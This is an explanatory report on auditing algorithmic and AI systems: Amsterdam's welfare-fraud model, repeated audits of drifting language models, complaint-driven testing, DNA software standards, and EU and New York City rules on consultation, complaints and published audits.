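The city addressed the objection it could fix by dropping age and other potentially discriminatory variables and cutting the total to 15. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. The manager of the later pilot thought the council would never have approved it, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Some of that emotion came from experience of an earlier scandal, in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

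Removing the variables didn't remove the bias. When the city ran the model on past applications in 2022, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The result also depended on the definition of fairness, as it had with COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which suggests the opposite bias. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each whole group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

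To do this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an employee checked the model's labels.

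Accounts of the pilot disagree. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was hardly better than the old process at identifying applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to beat the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, and that the bias test was inconclusive.

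Lighthouse's account of performance is more convincing because Lighthouse published its data and methods, though the city ran the calculations for privacy reasons and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. On bias, the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. "Inconclusive" fairly describes such a result, but it fits the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants less well, since Lighthouse calls that gap substantial.

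An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes the role of citizen participation as crucial, and the council's advice did change the design. The council's role in ending the project is less clear. The city continued for more than a year after the council told it to stop, and gave up only when its own tests failed to rule out discrimination. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

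Stopping didn't produce a fair system either, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check called the choice "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

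### Corrections and replies

Each finding should have a named person responsible for the correction, a deadline and a test of whether the correction worked. For the hospital's message, a manager might have two weeks to remove the line about somebody at home and add a phone number that patients can ring at any hour. The auditor should then test the new wording on people who haven't seen the old wording. If 4 of 40 new patients who live alone say they would hesitate to ring, the measured rate has fallen from 80% to 10%, although the true rate could be as high as 24%.

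The auditor should also consult the other groups again, because a correction for one group can harm another. When Amsterdam adjusted its model for nationality, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city missed this because its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children, and outside journalists found it instead.

People who took part should hear what the organisation decided, who decided it and why, particularly if it rejected their advice. OpenAI did part of this in a later project, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual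 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned some of those disagreements into proposed changes, using both an automated process and a researcher who read the responses. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It published the outcome and the participants' responses, which is more than most companies do.

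But it worked only on preferences that participants broadly shared and left disagreements among them to future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which would have taken little effort. The hospital could check this by reading its draft finding to the eight patients who objected, before the manager rewrites the message.

A reply achieves little if the organisation can then ignore the problem. The 2022 interview study suggests borrowing a rule from security research, under which a company gets a fixed period to repair a fault and the person who found it may publish it if the company misses the deadline. This gives the company time to act without bad publicity and gives users some leverage. For the hospital, the period should be short, since an estimated 64 more people a month would read the message and hesitate to ring.

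## Repeating the audit and revising its methods

Once the manager rewrites the hospital's message, the auditor's finding describes a message that patients no longer receive. Even a successful check of the new wording will go out of date when something else changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls for reassessment both at planned intervals and after important changes. Auditors can also monitor a system continuously. Each approach has its own blind spot:

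| Approach | What starts a check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date, such as the first of March | Faults that come and go between dates |
| Event | An update, a new use or a cluster of complaints | Changes that nobody announces and harms that nobody reports |
| Continuous monitoring | Software checks logs and test results all the time | Harms that leave no trace in the data |

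### Yearly audits, triggers and monitoring

If a fault is equally likely to start on any day, an average of six months will pass before the next yearly audit. By then the system may no longer be in use. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit three times over 13 months, making 248,400 requests in all. The audit gave language models a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. For the comparison across dates, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university.

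A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, so an old audit would still have been right about the direction of the bias but less reliable about its size. The fourth model's preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although this fall was not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests. Facchini can't say what caused the change, partly because the first round didn't record which model version produced the responses.

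Auditing after each update avoids the wait, but auditors have to know that an update has happened. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and in both cases Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It disclosed the change in a changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's answers wouldn't have known.

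User complaints can reveal unannounced changes, but slowly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model. Users complained within days, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

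Something similar happened the following spring with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints in mid-April, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced them to three separate changes. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

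Some delay is unavoidable when complaints trigger an investigation. Suppose a company receives 20 complaints a week on average and investigates whenever it gets 30 or more. Chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. A fault that adds five complaints a week will reach the threshold in about 18% of weeks, so the company will take five or six weeks on average to notice it. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but produce more false alarms.

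After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Continuous tests detect only the kinds of problems they measure, as the 2026 complaints suggest. Monitoring the readmission score could show within days that scores in one district had dropped, but it would never identify the man who stayed in bed.

Combining the three makes sense. Brundage and colleagues would check each part of a system as often as it tends to change, with automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and users' behaviour. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new evaluation. The hospital could check scores by district every week, repeat the main tests whenever the model, the cut-off or the use of the score changes, and telephone a sample of former patients every year whatever the other checks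 show. A company's internal audit team could also revise its plans continuously as new risks appear. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes this as the fastest way to respond, but practical mainly for teams with plenty of money and good information about risks.

### Turning a complaint into a permanent test

Suppose an electricity supplier has a customer-service chatbot. A customer moves out with £60 of credit, and the chatbot tells her she has lost the money. She complains, because the supplier's rules entitle her to a refund. The auditor reruns her conversation and confirms the error.

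The auditor first turns the complaint into a test containing the customer's question, the facts of her account and the result that counts as a pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends building tests from failures that users report, and wording each so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. "Tells her that she is owed £60 and how to claim it" would probably meet that standard, while "Gives a helpful answer about the credit" is too vague.

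The auditor then writes related cases, such as a customer who asks in Polish or a widow closing her husband's account. Some should involve customers who owe money, because a chatbot that promised everyone a refund would pass a test that included only customers who deserve one. Anthropic encountered this problem with web search. Testing Claude only on questions where it should search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

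A language model can write dozens of related cases in minutes, but somebody has to check the answers it marks as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined what happens when programmers accept generated tests without checking them. The researchers put faults into past software changes, and the generated tests treated between 8.4% and 16.9% of those faults as correct behaviour. Those tests checked program code, but a model that works out the "right" refund answer from the chatbot's existing replies could make the same mistake. The customer who complained and someone who knows the refund rules should both see the new cases.

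Before relying on the tests, the auditor runs them on the faulty version, which should fail, and then on the corrected one. As with the hospital's message, one run isn't enough. A version that still gets the refund wrong one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing one run but only about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row.

The tests then join a permanent set. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, proposes rerunning such a set whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change significantly. The set can't include everything that happens in real use, but *Ever-Improving Test Suite by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to pick out situations that existing tests don't cover. An auditor should also keep some of the related cases private. Otherwise the supplier could fix the system's answers only for the exact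 wording in the tests, leaving the fault in place for everyone who phrases the question differently.

### What to keep the same and what to change

New tests make an audit more relevant but harder to compare with the previous one. If auditors never change their methods, though, they can miss a problem that has shifted to an area their tests don't cover.

Facchini found an example in DeepSeek's models. Among founders who received funding, the gap in average investment between those from elite universities and those from other universities shrank from about €30,400 under the old model to €9,400 under its successor. An audit that measured only those amounts would have reported a large improvement, but the gap in the share of founders who got any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini could see both changes because the requests were identical and the records included every decision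 as well as every amount. Auditors who keep the full answers face less of a trade-off between adapting their methods and comparing results over time, because they can apply a better measure to the old answers too.

The two-part test design suggested for comparing hospitals also works for repeated audits. The auditor repeats a fixed core of tests and adds a part that changes, which customers help choose. Suppose the electricity supplier's core has 400 conversations in four groups. One group covers people with powered medical equipment at home, whom the chatbot must pass to a member of staff during a power cut. For the changing part, a customer panel picks people with little English in the first audit and bereaved customers in the second. The supplier updates the chatbot between the two audits.

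| Conversations | Passes in first audit | Passes in second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Core: bills | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Core: moving home | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Core: trouble paying | 86 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Core: medical equipment | 90 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Core total | 358 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Changing part | 70 of 100 (little English) | 60 of 100 (bereaved customers) |

The core total has barely changed, but the chatbot now fails 28 of 100 people with medical equipment, up from 10. If the update had made no difference to that group, a change this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to run first after a change, groups tests because a single failure may be random and a total can hide which behaviour has got worse.

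The drop from 70 to 60 passes in the changing part can't show a trend, because the two panels' questions were about different people. Combining the changing part with the core would be more misleading, because the overall pass rate would fall from 85.6% to 84% even though the core improved slightly. The auditor should report the two parts separately. The failures with bereaved customers are still findings, and the auditor can add those tests to the core next time.

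The refund complaint arrived after the first audit and led to 20 new tests. The auditor runs them on both the old chatbot, which the supplier has kept, and the new one. The old version passes 4 and the new one passes 18, which is good evidence that the correction mostly worked. Future reports can give results for both the original 400 conversations and the enlarged core, so readers can still follow the longer trend.

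*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) tested several statistical methods on simulated audits before and after an update. Methods that produced definite conclusions more often sometimes produced more correct ones, but they also produced more wrong ones, including that a disparity had shrunk when it hadn't. Since a supplier will want the second report to show that a gap between groups has narrowed, the auditor should choose the method and the smallest improvement worth reporting before seeing the results.

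### Five DNA software audits that met a weak standard

A fixed core also depends on what the written requirements make the auditor test. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples that may mix several people's DNA. An analyst estimates how many people contributed to a sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the DNA results would be if a suspect contributed with how likely they would be if the suspect did not. A laboratory must test the software itself before using it on cases, and the 2020 standard ASB 018 sets out what those tests must cover.

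The researchers worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet. They then read five audit reports, totalling more than 280 pages, from four laboratories that had tested versions of a program called STRmix between 2016 and 2024. When they read each ambiguous requirement in the most lenient way, all five audits complied, although three were finished before the standard existed. But none achieved the standard's main purpose, which was to use the failures an audit found to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse.

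Vague wording in the standard explains much of the gap. The standard requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors, but not to measure how it affects accuracy. Two laboratories ran their main tests with the true number, which an analyst on a real case wouldn't know. In New York's tests, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard also requires "sufficient" studies without defining the word. Maryland used one sample to check how much results varied between runs, while New York used eight. Maryland missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests and described the software as performing "as expected", but it hadn't specified the expected results.

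In its repeat audit of version 2.6.2, Palm Beach didn't measure the variation between runs again, suggesting that its earlier tests of version 2.4 and other experiments were enough. The standard also bases checks after an update on the developer's list of changes, so a laboratory could comply without looking for effects the developer had overlooked.

A standard can be more specific without setting the same threshold for everyone. Laboratories handle different cases, and Jin and colleagues would let each choose its own limits as long as it states them beforehand in a form that a test could show to be wrong. The same approach would work for the chatbot. "The auditor shall consider complaints" permits almost anything, whereas "the auditor shall turn each confirmed complaint into a test, or publish the reason for not doing so" lets the auditor decide what to put in each test while allowing others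 to see when the auditor hasn't acted.

Who writes the requirements matters too. Laboratories benefit from flexible wording because it lets them carry on as before, while a defendant suffers the consequences of a false match. The standard mentions the confidence of laboratories' "customers", which Jin and colleagues take to mean those who pay for the tests, such as prosecutors. The researchers recommend also involving people who won't use the standard, particularly defence lawyers, who would have a reason to ask what "sufficient" means. This remedy is plausible, but the study didn't compare standards written with and without such people.

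The study has other limits. About 100 American laboratories probably have reports like these, but only five were in the public collection the researchers used. An official assessor might have read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. But courts do rely on compliance, and in 2023 a federal court counted it in favour of admitting results from one of these programs.

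### Keeping the same people, or replacing them

Stakeholders who return for several audits remember what the company promised last time and need less explanation, but they also get tired. Reading all 400 core conversations takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Software can check most of these, leaving the panel to choose the conversations that change between audits and to judge the answers on which software and experts disagree. The supplier should pay people for each round and begin by telling them what changed because of the last one.

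Some panel members will leave anyway. If a quarter of a 12-person panel drops out between audits, about five of the original members will remain by the fourth audit. Those who leave may be the ones with the least time or the worst health, so the auditor should check both the panel's size and whether it still includes the people most at risk.

When a panel's members change between audits, its ratings can change even if the chatbot hasn't. According to Anthropic's guide to testing, tired or different reviewers can affect the results when people read conversations. Suppose the panel finds 80% of answers acceptable in the first audit, and a partly new panel accepts 70% in the second. The auditor can mix a sample of the first audit's answers in with the new ones, with the dates removed. If the new panel also accepts only 70% of the old answers, it is probably stricter than the first panel, and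 the chatbot may be no worse.

Long service can also weaken panel members' independence. After several years, they may like the supplier's staff, depend on the fee and accept the supplier's account of what it can afford to fix. Auditors face similar pressures, as the argument over METR's ties to AI companies showed. In the DNA audits, the dependence was more direct. The laboratories used a report template from STRmix's developers, and a memo in Colorado's report suggests that the developers carried out at least part of the audit.

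Rotating the panel's members brings in people who will question what the others have come to accept, but replacing everyone at once would lose what the panel learned from earlier audits. A supplier could also use rotation to remove its most persistent critic. A reasonable compromise is to replace a third of the panel after each audit, so that everyone serves for three audits and two thirds of the members always have experience. The auditor or a customer organisation should choose the replacements, under terms that everybody knows from the start. Departing members can leave their successors a list of unresolved complaints, and the supplier should have to answer it even if nobody on the new panel would have raised them.

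## What laws and standards require

In most places, no law requires an electricity supplier to set up a customer panel or answer the panel's complaints. Laws and standards on AI contain four duties that affect stakeholder input: consulting affected people, accepting complaints, repeating audits and publishing results. People often confuse these duties. A hospital could run a complaint line and publish a yearly audit of its readmission score without asking any patients what the audit should check.

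The duties vary widely across two EU laws, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, a White House memo to federal agencies and New York City's law on hiring software:

| Instrument | Consulting affected people | Accepting complaints | Repeating the check | Publishing results | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Encouraged | Anyone can complain to a national authority | Suppliers monitor high-risk systems, and users of those systems update their impact assessments | Public bodies file a summary in an EU database | Binding, but most high-risk duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
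| EU Digital Services Act | Encouraged | Platforms must handle complaints about their moderation decisions | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Required, with redactions allowed | Binding on the largest platforms and search engines since 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No duty | Voluntary, published in January 2023 |
| White House memo M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Agencies offer appeals | Continuing monitoring | Yearly list of AI uses | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers; issued in April 2025 with a one-year deadline |
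| New York City Local Law 144 | No duty | The city accepts complaints | Yearly audit | Summary on the employer's website | Binding on employers, enforced since July 2023 |

### Consultation in the two EU laws

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the harms it could cause them, and explain what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. A public hospital that used the readmission score to decide who gets a home visit would probably have to do this assessment.

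But the hospital wouldn't have to speak to anyone in those groups. According to recital 96, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but recitals are introductory text that explains an EU law without creating duties of its own. The hospital could therefore comply by writing "patients in the outlying district" on its form and guessing what might go wrong for them.

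Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance after release. This data can include complaints, but the provider doesn't have to seek out the people affected. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken complain to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account when it plans its checks, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a remedy.

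Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include tools for screening job applicants and scoring credit. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists a separate delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Postponing the duties also weakens the right to complain, because someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will have few high-risk duties on which to base a complaint.

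The Digital Services Act imposes a much firmer audit duty. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including those from the algorithms that choose what each user sees. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results, though they can remove confidential information. Consultation again appears in a recital, which encourages platforms to involve representatives of users and affected groups "where appropriate". Platforms that consult people when assessing or reducing risks must publish information about it, so outsiders can question platforms that report no consultation.

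### American federal guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has the most detailed advice on participation, but companies do not have to follow it unless a contract or another law requires them to. It recommends consulting domain experts, users and affected communities as necessary. It also recommends giving end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and including their reports in the measures used to evaluate the system.

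Memo M-25-21, from the White House budget office, sets the strictest consultation requirement of the five, but it applies only to the federal government's use of AI. For "high-impact" systems, such as those that largely determine whether someone gets a benefit, agencies must consult end users and the public and incorporate their feedback. They must also test and monitor the system and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing for a particular system.

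The memo replaced one from 2024 that told agencies to consult "affected communities", including underserved ones. The public still includes affected people, but an agency can more easily satisfy the new wording without seeking out those the system is most likely to harm.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer in the city can use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains these rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

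The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men apply for a job and the tool advances 100 of them, a rate of 50%. If 150 women apply and 54 advance, their rate is 36% and their impact ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 would require the employer in this example to publish the 0.72 but not to change or stop using the tool, which other discrimination laws might require.

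For a tool that gives candidates scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity in the decision that matters to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

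The law doesn't require auditors to consult applicants, employees, unions or disability groups at any stage. An auditor could therefore miss something an applicant might have pointed out, such as that the employer never interviews anyone who scores near the median. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can comply without checking whether a video interview marks down people who stammer or a personality test marks down older applicants.

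Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had held several public hearings while writing the city's rules, as well as roundtables with auditors, employers and civil rights groups. But taking part in a hearing about what all audits must contain is different from helping to decide what one employer's audit should examine. Earlier research found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as age and disability.

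### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and employers post the reports in different places. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the two could be compared only if someone had saved the first.

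Of the audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Low ratios can occur by chance, so this result doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. For example, if a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of race, and an audit compares ten groups of 50 people with one very large group, there is about a 46% chance that at least one ratio will fall below 0.8. A low ratio is a reason to collect more data or examine how the tool works, but the law doesn't require either step.

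The results can also make a tool look fairer than it is. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits were missing it for more applicants than they had it for. DCWP doesn't let auditors guess, so these people drop out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make by assuming that all of them belonged to one group, then calculating that group's lowest and highest possible selection rates:

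- Suppose 50 of 100 men advance and 45 of 100 women do. The women's impact ratio is 0.9, which looks fine.
- Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64.
- If all 40 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 85 out of 140, or 61%, and the ratio would be 1.21.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, auditors still couldn't rule out a problem in many audits. Asking applicants why they skip the question might help more than developing another formula.

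An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An audit of 10,000 applicants could therefore omit 199 Native Americans, even though 199 people are enough for a useful calculation. Auditors frequently left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants under this rule.

Auditors can use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor randomly generated the applicants' scores. Random scores will show roughly equal results for every group, whatever the real tool does. Other reports used real data from several employers, and a reader often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

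Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old ones, a standard machine-readable format, and checks for more groups. The first three are cheap and would help anyone who wants to question an audit, but they wouldn't give applicants any influence over what the next audit measures.

### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

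The students couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score and 30% each on a CV and a test needs an audit. An employer that uses the same tool but gives all three equal weight doesn't need one, even though an outsider would see the same application form in both cases.

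A covered employer may also have a reason not to publish its audit results. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. A law that requires publication but sets no pass mark therefore puts employers that comply at greater legal risk than those that don't, unless someone is checking for employers that haven't published.

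### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective".

When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of test calls at 12, so the true share of misdirected calls could be well above or below 75%.

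DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to both the vendor's post and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. This is consistent with Mayuga's June 2025 testimony that the department had not received a significant number. But Timko and Schmidt's summary mentions "many" unresolved complaints, which is hard to reconcile with two, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

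If it is right, misdirected calls explain only a small part of why so few complaints arrived. Even if three quarters of real complaints had gone astray, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in two years. A bigger obstacle is probably that rejected applicants rarely know a tool was involved. DCWP's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which someone who never received the required notice is unlikely to know. The department also handles only complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices. Discrimination claims go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, either directly from the applicant or by referral from DCWP.

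The Comptroller also rechecked DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. One company can have several violations, so this doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. Researchers had already identified these companies as publishing audits, and nobody had checked the much larger group that published nothing.

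DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it did neither when deciding about possible violations. Mayuga had told the council that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. This lack of expertise and resources fairly explains the missed problems, but it makes the failure to consult the technology office harder to defend.

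*Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints because the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

### What the city has changed

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells Local Law 144 audits and benefits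 when employers expect stricter enforcement.

Those refusals matter more than the improvements to the phone line. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its source had produced almost no evidence of any kind. The department could learn more by asking a few hundred recent job applicants whether they had received a notice, then checking what software the employers they applied to had used.

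The department has since gained a new commissioner and more money. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reports 409 staff in May and authority to employ 561, the most the department has ever had. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. These changes make proactive checks more feasible. Levine's testimony lists settlements with delivery apps and fast-food franchisees, among others, but no case under Local Law 144.

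The complaint process looks somewhat clearer. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the three violations people can report online without creating an account. The page still has a note that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

A bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by creating an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with its own complaint portal and a duty to reach out to the public. Hoodline reported that month that the bill was awaiting a committee hearing. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. The original bill for that law would have included feedback from civil service employees, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024). Employees can describe how a promotion tool affected them, but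 most people rejected by a hiring tool never become employees, so the city would also have to contact applicants to hear from them.

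## Whether participation improves audit quality

Contacting rejected job applicants costs money that a city could spend on more expert testing. To choose between them, someone has to say what makes one audit better than another. Audit quality is how well an audit finds real and important problems, supports its conclusions and leads to correction. Researchers can measure at least eight parts of it, and each measure has a weakness:

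| Part of quality | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | Distinct faults that nobody had recorded before | One fault may appear under several names |
| Share confirmed | Reported faults that an independent checker upholds | The share changes with the checker |
| Severity | How badly each fault hurts the people it affects most | Raters may not know what a fault costs someone |
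| Coverage | Affected groups whose problems the audit could have detected | One quick test can make a group look covered |
| Reproducibility | Whether a second team using the same method reaches the same findings | Both teams may share a blind spot |
| Corrections | Faults that the organisation fixes and that stay fixed | Organisations may fix the easy ones first |
| Cost | Money and hours, including participants' time | Budgets leave out unpaid work |
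| Perceived legitimacy | Whether affected people think the audit was fair | A pleasant meeting can raise it without changing anything |

Any comparison of audits needs to measure perceived legitimacy separately from how well the audits find faults. Patients might trust an audit that missed every dangerous fault, and their trust wouldn't make up for the faults.

### Longer lists and confirmed problems

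An audit can list fewer problems than another and still be better. Suppose one audit lists 40 problems, but 12 are duplicates and testers can reproduce only 10 of the other 28, two of them serious. Another audit lists 15 problems, and testers can reproduce 12 of them, including six serious ones.

Software testers already score lists of defects by precision, the share of reported defects that are real, and recall, the share of all known defects that a list includes. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) used both measures to compare how well human inspectors and AI models found usability defects in screenshots. ChatGPT reported 30 duplicates and Gemini eight, while the inspectors grouped repeated defects together. The two AI models together found about 46% of the defects that the inspectors found. Combining the inspectors with Gemini gave the best result, with 88% precision and 84% recall.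 Newer models would probably do better, but an AI audit could use the same scoring. Its weakness is that recall covers only defects that somebody in the study found, so a fault that everyone missed doesn't lower anyone's score.

A longer list of possible harms can still help auditors decide what to check. People who used *Farsight* (2024), a tool for imagining the harms an AI application might cause, listed about four more harms on average than they did with an existing guide. The two sets of harms did not differ significantly in likelihood or severity. Participants were predicting harms, so the higher count doesn't show that any system had more faults.

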